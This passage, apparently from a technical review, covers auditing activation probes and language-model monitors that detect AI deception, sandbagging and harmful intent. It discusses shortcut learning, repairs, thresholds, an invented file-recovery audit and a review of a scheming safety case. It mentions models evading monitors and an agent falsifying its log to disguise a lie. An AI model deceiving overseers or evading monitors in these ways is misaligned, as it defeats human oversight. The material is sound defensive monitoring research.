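The test can also make its own labels wrong, since deleting "ransomware" from a request to write ransomware may leave a request that nobody would call malicious. Pairs of requests that share vocabulary but differ in intent avoid this problem, and the paper used them to find further weaknesses in the probes. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs substantially improved the probes. *False Sense of Security* likewise found that probes for malicious inputs had learned trigger words and patterns in how instructions are phrased.

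Style can mislead a probe as much as vocabulary can. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All of them had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Kumar then tested two of them on eight other styles, such as pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, and retrained them with four of those styles added to the training data.

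| Training data | Test styles | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | all eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary text and four styles | the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model had seemed more fragile, but the difference disappeared with broader training data. Kumar concludes from this that probes fail because of their narrow training data, not their architecture.

Kumar also trained probes on the first few *principal components* of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. The AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80 with one component, above 0.90 on every model with five, and at least 0.977 with ten. Kumar takes this as evidence against a single direction for deception, but it shows only that the direction of greatest variation is a poor lie detector. Another direction could still be a good one, because a linear probe on five components still computes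 one weighted sum of the activations and so uses a single direction, as does the full probe that scored 0.998.

Kumar's labels cast more serious doubt on what the wider training restored. The deceptive examples came from models instructed to answer falsely, but in 29% to 41% of them the model may have answered correctly anyway. If a probe ranked even 29% of the deceptive examples no higher than honest answers, its AUROC would be at most about 0.86. The probes reached 0.998, so they must have given high scores to correct answers too, and were probably detecting the instruction to lie. The retrained probes may also be detecting that instruction, but in more styles.

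### Narrow data or a structural limit

If the problem is narrow data, a developer should collect more kinds of examples, but if the limit is structural, the developer needs another kind of probe, or several.

Other work besides Kumar's experiment also suggests that narrow training data causes failures. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed most of the failures they found by changing the training data of a linear probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on up to 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, and scores on agents with secret side tasks were still rising at the largest size. They balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where they used a model's own lies, they also added text the model hadn't written, so that a probe couldn't use the origin of the text as a shortcut.

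The same experiment shows that the form of the probe can also matter. On Kimi K3, the linear probes reached 0.89 with all the data, while two designs that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98. On most of the larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) traces some false alarms on harmless biology questions to the design of the probes. Probes that score a text as it arrives can react to a single sensitive term, so the paper trains them to require evidence from several parts of the text before flagging it.

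Natarajan and colleagues argue for a different limit, that deception is too varied for a universal detector. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets, while the generic probe did far worse on several. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe trained on a dataset can also learn that dataset's shortcuts. The high scores do suggest that a linear probe is adequate for each dataset separately.

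Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, point to an explanation that lies between the two. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception:

| Test set | Trained on role-play, all activations | Trained on role-play, selected components | Trained on the test set's kind of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
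| Reports that hide insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The last column shows that the activations encoded the information linearly. In the middle column, the probe's weights come from role-play alone, but it could use only about 15 principal components. A search had picked those components for how well they worked on labelled examples of the target, so the figures are an upper limit on what a developer could expect without such examples. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of what each one seemed to encode, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

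Activations have thousands of entries, so many settings of the monitor's weights fit a small dataset equally well, as Cover's count implies. Some of these settings use the shortcut and others use the property, and nothing in the data favours the ones that use the property. More varied data make settings that use the shortcut fit worse, and using fewer components can leave the monitor unable to represent the shortcut.

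The rule for choosing a probe's weights also affects how much the probe relies on topic. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 on average in a topic feature and by 1 in a feature for the action requested, and the variances within each group are 4 and 0.25. A probe that uses these differences as weights gives the topic twice the weight of the action. *Whitening* divides each difference by the feature's variance within each group (when the features are uncorrelated), which gives weights of 0.5 for the topic and 4 for the action. Schwarz found that whitened probes had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the twins without training on any of them. Those probes had also learned from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories instead of 200 requests, so the result can't be attributed to whitening alone.

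On balance, the data explain most of the large failures, and the monitor's form explains smaller differences on particular models. Changing the data or the form doesn't help when the label depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether someone who asks for help with malware has permission to analyse it.

### Four checks for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts with four kinds of test, each of which leaves something open.

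| Check | What a poor result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The probe relies on something both members share, such as the topic | The members may differ in some other way, such as vocabulary |
| Removing words | The probe needs those words, or their removal changed the label | The probe may use words or patterns that remain |
| Transfer to another dataset | The learned rule doesn't carry over | Both datasets may contain the same shortcut |
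| Changing the direction inside the model | The model's behaviour doesn't depend on that direction at that layer | The direction may stand for something else that affects behaviour |

When testing a probe on matched pairs, the developer should set the threshold beforehand on ordinary data, then report the share of examples with the property that the probe flags and the share without it that it flags. The probe can score the example with the property higher in most pairs even when the threshold fails to separate the two groups. Training a word-counting classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest shows how well vocabulary alone still predicts the property.

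Comparing two groups that should get the same label also helps. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that use text embeddings to identify sandbagging. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model. They could also distinguish one model's honest answers from another's, so they had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

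Subtracting one probe score from another can sometimes cancel the effect of a shortcut in the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model whether it responded truthfully, score the same transcript with "Yes" and with "No" as the reply, and take the difference between the two scores. If a role-play setting adds 3 to both scores, the difference stays the same. The subtraction removes only effects that add equally to both scores, so a setting that changes how the model represents the truth can still cause errors in the probe's scores.

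When removing words, the developer should have someone relabel the edited text without seeing the original, and delete the same number of random words for comparison. The filtering in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* was a test of this kind.

To test transfer, the developer trains a probe on each dataset in turn and tests it on all the others with the same threshold. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the learned direction is irrelevant to the new cases, while one near 0.1 suggests that something in them reverses it, so the two results call for different responses. If a probe trained directly on the new dataset does well, as in Yoo and Skapars's experiment, the activations and the probe's form are probably adequate for that dataset. Kumar also checked whether transfer failed because each kind of deception was easiest to read at a different layer. Moving the probe to the other dataset's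 best layer and retraining it there didn't help on the 12B and 27B models.

### Whether the model uses the direction

The last check changes the model's activations while it writes. To remove a probe's direction w from an activation vector h, the developer replaces h with

h − (w·h / |w|²) w

at every token, which brings the probe's weighted sum to zero. If the model then lies less often in scenarios where it used to lie, and removing random directions has no such effect, its lying probably depended on the direction. The developer should also test ordinary tasks, because a model that has lost the ability to follow the scenario will lie less too. Adding a multiple of w in honest scenarios tests the reverse, whether the direction can cause lies.

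Adding a probe's direction to an activation and removing it can give different results. Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the first of two entries, and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). Adding five times those weights raises the first entry by 3, which may well change the behaviour. But for the activation (4, −3) the weighted sum is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so removing the direction changes nothing, and the first entry stays at 4. A change in behaviour after adding the direction therefore doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses it. If removing the direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may still use the information, because there may be a copy in another direction or a later layer may rebuild it.

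The evidence is good for refusal. Arditi and colleagues, whom Yoo and Skapars cite, showed in 2024 that a single direction can control whether a model refuses. Yoo and Skapars did not test their own deception components this way, so they can't say whether the model uses them.

A direction can causally affect lying without representing it. If a system prompt orders a model to lie, removing a direction for obedience would make the model lie less, and adding it would make the model lie more, so a probe for obedience would pass both tests as a lie detector. The sums in brackets would not reveal the mistake, because the obedient answer there is also the false one. Sums where the correct answer follows the required format and the wrong one breaks it would reveal the mistake, because the probe would flag the correct answer as the lie.

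## Repairing a monitor that fails, and recording the result

Once developers know why a monitor fails, they usually have only a few repairs to choose from. The diagnosis has to come first, because a monitor whose input lacks the information it needs won't improve with another layer, a more complex formula or more labels.

| What failed | Possible repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The input lacks an argument of the target | More context, a stored record, an executed second run | Longer inputs, database access, extra runs |
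| The property isn't readable at the chosen place | Another layer or token, several layers at once, a follow-up question | Little for a layer, some delay for a question |
| The form can't express the rule | A product term, another pooling rule, a pairwise scorer | Little, except that a pairwise scorer reads two responses |
| Training missed a rule the form can express | More varied data, better labels, a new threshold | Labelling and training time |

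More context can help even when no monitor could work with the original input. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) studies attacks split into fragments among several AI agents. The total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless fragments limits how well a monitor can detect these attacks from one fragment, but this limit doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the assembled whole.

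If the missing argument is a stored fact, using the stored value is a better choice than a second run. In Xu's tests, monitors with an explicit rule did better that way. Properties such as sycophancy have no stored answer, so detecting them requires a second run, or many runs if replies vary by chance.

Moving a probe to another layer adds very little delay. On a model with 7 billion parameters, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found no measurable delay from capturing one layer for a single request, and a delay of 0.067% for batches of eight. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by reading six, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. They also compared follow-up questions and found that the wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models from the same family with 9 billion or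 more.

The polynomial probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) can compute the weighted sum first and add product terms only when the result is ambiguous. Used this way, they performed about as well as the full polynomial and needed only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

Getting better data is often the most expensive repair, but a developer can reuse old data. Hollinsworth and colleagues made about three quarters of their 163,016 transcripts by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. They estimated that 0.74% of their labels were wrong.

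### What a language-model monitor costs

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of monitoring one conversation:

cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × samples × tokens written

Here "samples" is the number of verdicts the developer averages for each score. This example assumes a conversation of 20 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that writes 100 tokens per verdict, and invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

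| Monitor | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each message once | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 cents |
| Rereads the conversation after every message | 105,000 | 2,000 | 11.5 cents |
| The same, averaging five verdicts | 105,000 | 10,000 | 15.5 cents |
| The same, for the 8% of conversations that a probe passes on | 8,400 on average | 800 on average | 1.2 cents |

Rereading makes long conversations expensive to monitor, because the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of messages. Running a probe first saves most of this cost. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test loss than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

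### When no repair is affordable

A developer who can't supply the missing input can narrow the claim, for example from relative harm to replies that contradict a stored record.

The other option is to let the monitor answer "cannot tell". Suppose the input determines the label in 80% of cases and gives no information about it in the other 20%. A monitor that guesses in those other cases is right 90% of the time, but nobody can tell which answers were guesses. If it answers "cannot tell" instead, every verdict it does give is right, and the developer can send the remaining 20% to a person. Xu found that language models rarely choose this answer by themselves, so a program should give it whenever a required field is missing.

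*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applies the same principle to thresholds. One of its tests had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the monitor raised no alarms at all. The paper reports this as an abstention, because reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have made it look like a success.

### When a second monitor helps

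Adding a monitor gives a developer new information only if the new monitor can distinguish two situations that none of the existing monitors can. Mahran proves this in one step, from the fact that a group of monitors can distinguish two situations exactly when at least one of its members can.

The table shows what three monitors receive when an agent reports on its tests. One reads the whole transcript, one reads only the reply, and one is a program that reruns the tests.

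| Situation | Transcript reader | Reply reader | Test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | "Pass", clean log | "Pass" | pass |
| Honest mistake (the log is out of date) | "Pass", clean log | "Pass" | fail |
| Lie | "Pass", failure in the log | "Pass" | fail |
| Honest report of a failure | "Fail", failure in the log | "Fail" | fail |

The transcript reader can't distinguish an honest success from an honest mistake. Adding the reply reader doesn't help, even if it is a much larger model, because any two situations with different replies also have different transcripts. The test runner gives the same result in three of the four situations, but it separates the two that the transcript reader confuses, so the test runner and transcript reader together can identify all four.

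Whether the developer needs that depends on the target. The transcript reader is enough to catch lies, because the lie is the only situation with a "Pass" and a failure in the log. Catching false statements also requires the test runner, but the reply reader could then replace the transcript reader, since a statement is false here exactly when the reply is "Pass" and the tests fail. Whoever combines the monitors needs the actual reply and test result, because two separate alarms may not preserve that information.

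Mahran's criterion leaves out random errors. Averaging five verdicts from one language model may reduce noise, even though the repeated verdicts add no new distinctions. Two monitors with access to the same information can also extract different things from it. The second stage of the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with a separate classifier, and the complete system was the most robust and efficient of the four the paper compared.

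A second source is also useful when the monitored model can falsify the first. Mahran proves that if the developer checks the sources against one another, a model that controls one source can hide only differences that every other source misses. For example, an agent that rewrote its log could pass off a lie as an honest mistake, because the tests fail in both cases, but not as a success, because the test runner would still report the failure.

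### One audit from start to verdict

The figures in this example are invented. A company stores customers' files and offers an AI assistant that helps recover damaged ones. The company already uses a reward model to score the assistant's replies. It adds a linear head to the reward model's last hidden state, which is the final token's activation vector in the last layer. The head is meant to flag replies that leave a customer worse off than a refusal would, but its balanced accuracy is only 66%.

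The company first defines what the monitor should detect. A refusal sends the customer to a technician, who inspects both copies of the files, one in the cloud and one on the customer's computer, and restores the good one the next day. A reply is harmful if the customer loses files that the technician would have saved. The label therefore depends on what the reply tells the customer to do, which copy is damaged, and what the technician would have done. The company uses the technician's procedure as the baseline because it is the same for every customer.

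The search for indistinguishable pairs immediately finds one. The reply "Restore from the cloud copy" solves the problem within an hour if the copy on the computer is damaged. If the cloud copy is damaged instead, following that advice overwrites the last good copy. The reward model receives only the question and the reply, which are the same in both situations.

To measure the effect, the company builds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless development cases. In half of each group, the *text cases*, the text determines the label. For example, the reply may tell the customer to erase both copies. In the other half, the *copy cases*, the reply recommends restoring from one of the copies, and a coin flip determines which copy is damaged. The text of the copy cases has the same distribution under both labels, so TV across all 2,000 cases is at most 0.5 and the ceiling is 75%. The head scores 82%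 on the text cases and 50% on the copy cases.

The company adds a line to the reward model's input, taken from the customer's account record, that names the damaged copy. A program confirms that no two development cases with different labels now have the same input, but the retrained head improves by only one point.

The company then trains a separate probe to read the name of the damaged copy from the reward model's activations. This probe scores 55% at the last layer and 98% at layer 20 of 32. Training shaped the last layer to produce a single quality score, which may be why the added fact is hard to read there. Moving the head to layer 20 has no drawback and helps with the text cases, but accuracy on the copy cases stays at chance.

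The remaining problem is that the monitor's head is linear. A copy case is harmful when the reply recommends the damaged copy, so the rule compares two binary facts, which copy is damaged and which copy the reply recommends, as in the XOR problem. If layer 20 encodes these facts only separately, a linear head can't get more than 75% of the copy cases right. The company trains another probe to read which copy the reply recommends, and gives the head the product of the two probes' scores as an extra input. Accuracy on the copy cases rises to 94%.

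| Monitor | Text cases | Copy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 82% | 50% | 66% |
| Account record added to the input | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| Head moved to layer 20 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Product term added | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Matched pairs added to the training data | 91% | 94% | 92.5% |

A pairwise scorer that compared each reply with the refusal would not have repaired the original monitor. The refusal is the same text for every customer, so it does not help identify which copy is damaged.

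The last row of the table comes from a test for shortcuts. The company writes matched pairs in which the same deletion command applies either to the customer's files or to an empty test folder. The monitor flags 88% of the harmful replies and 35% of the harmless ones, so it partly relies on the command itself. After the company adds 1,500 such pairs to the training data, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful replies and 6% of the harmless ones in new pairs. The score on the development cases hardly changes, because they contain few harmless deletions.

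The company is willing to interrupt 5% of harmless conversations. A 5% false-alarm rate per reply would be far too high, since a conversation with ten harmless replies would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of a false alarm if the errors were independent. The company therefore scores each conversation by its highest-scoring reply and sets the threshold on those scores.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* explains that it takes at least 59 harmless conversations to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that none of m independent harmless conversations scored above the threshold would be 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. The company has 400, so by the same reasoning it can set the threshold at the thirteenth-highest score.

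This guarantee holds only if later traffic resembles the 400 conversations. In one of the paper's experiments, thresholds meant to produce a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

The company therefore re-tests the finished monitor on 300 harmful and 300 harmless conversations that come from a later month and have not been used for anything else. The monitor flags 246 of the harmful ones (82%) and 12 of the harmless ones (4%). The company had decided beforehand to require at least 80% and at most 5%, so the monitor passes narrowly. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 77% to 86%, so the true rate could be below the required 80%. In a further 6% of conversations the account record is missing, and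 a program returns "cannot tell" and sends the customer to a technician.

The verdict covers a narrower claim than the company's original one. The claim is now that, among file-recovery conversations with an account record, the monitor catches about four in five of those where a reply would make the customer lose files that a technician would have saved.

### What the record should contain

A record of the audit lets somebody else check this claim and notice when it no longer holds. For the example it might look like this:

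| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and arguments | Customer loses files that a technician would have saved; depends on the reply, the damaged copy and the technician's procedure |
| Input | Question, reply, one line of the account record |
| Versions and reading point | Versions of the assistant, reward model and monitor; layer 20, final token |
| Function class | Weighted sum plus one product of two probe scores |
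| Indistinguishable pairs | Same text with a different damaged copy (repaired); same text and record, but the record is out of date (not repaired) |
| Ceiling | 75% without the account record; no lower limit than 100% found on the development cases with it |
| Shortcuts tested | Deletion commands; harmless uses flagged fell from 35% to 6% |
| Threshold | Highest score in a conversation, set on 400 harmless conversations |
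| Re-test | 82% caught, 4% false alarms; "cannot tell" in 6% of conversations |
| Void after | A change to the reward model, the assistant, the account record or the technician's procedure |

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* proposes eight fields for claims about activation monitors, and two of them are easy to forget. One is the rule for which cases count as the same, such as rewordings of one request. The other is the best alternative monitor that could have decided at the same moment.

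The record should also include the settings that determine which activations a probe receives. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes on live traffic and keeps these settings in a separate file, so people can review them without reading the probe's code. The design also requires a wrong setting to raise an error, because a probe that receives the wrong activations still produces scores and the mistake could go unnoticed.

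### When the record expires

Some model updates are much riskier for probes than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on several open models, then changed the models without changing the probes. *Quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, mostly preserved the probes' performance, but fine-tuning often reduced it. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model refuses or complies were comparatively stable. Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after any fine-tuning and suggests repairing an old probe by realigning it with the new activations, which requires no new labels.

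A developer also needs a rule for how far a monitor's performance can drop before it needs repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUROC on the same prompts falls by at least five points. That rule can miss a shift in the scores that makes the old threshold unsuitable. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless requests may now score above the threshold. The developer should also remeasure the false-alarm rate.

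In the file-recovery example, different updates invalidate different parts of the record. Fine-tuning the reward model changes its activations, so the company has to repeat the checks of the layer, the form and the threshold. A new version of the assistant leaves the reward model's activations for any given text unchanged, but it may write replies unlike those in the re-test. If technicians start needing a week instead of a day, some labels may change even though neither model has changed.

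Models trained or prompted against a monitor have learned to evade it, so a pass applies only to the model and conditions tested. AISI identifies more than twenty ways oversight of AI systems could degrade, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. An expiry date in the record forces a new check even if nobody has noticed a change.

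### What reviewers of safety cases ask for

An audit record can serve as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

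Much of what the reviewers found missing was basic description. They couldn't tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also couldn't tell which employees would use the model, or whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy it. The case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

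Their recommendations cover much the same information as the audit record. They want developers to state the exact versions of the model and its monitors, the thresholds and how the developer chose them, the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, and the changes that would invalidate it. When a case relies on monitoring, they also want reviewers to receive monitor outputs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the monitor was running in the setting the case describes. This last item is easy to overlook because a record can describe a good monitor even if it was not running.

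The reviewers also ask how long a case is valid. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach that capability either. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes are absent, such as a model's awareness of its situation. They would treat a case as valid only within measurable limits on capability and deployment, and would set triggers for a new evaluation. Redwood Research proposes that outside experts review the evidence on whether monitors can follow models' reasoning. These reviews would happen about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new architecture or training method greatly increases the room for hidden reasoning.

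These recommendations don't tell a developer what the law requires. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework involves evaluating models against capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. An audit record covers what a monitor can detect rather than what a model can do, so meeting a requirement for one kind of evidence may not meet a requirement for the other. A developer who wants to use an audit record for compliance has to check the wording of the applicable laws and the company's own framework.
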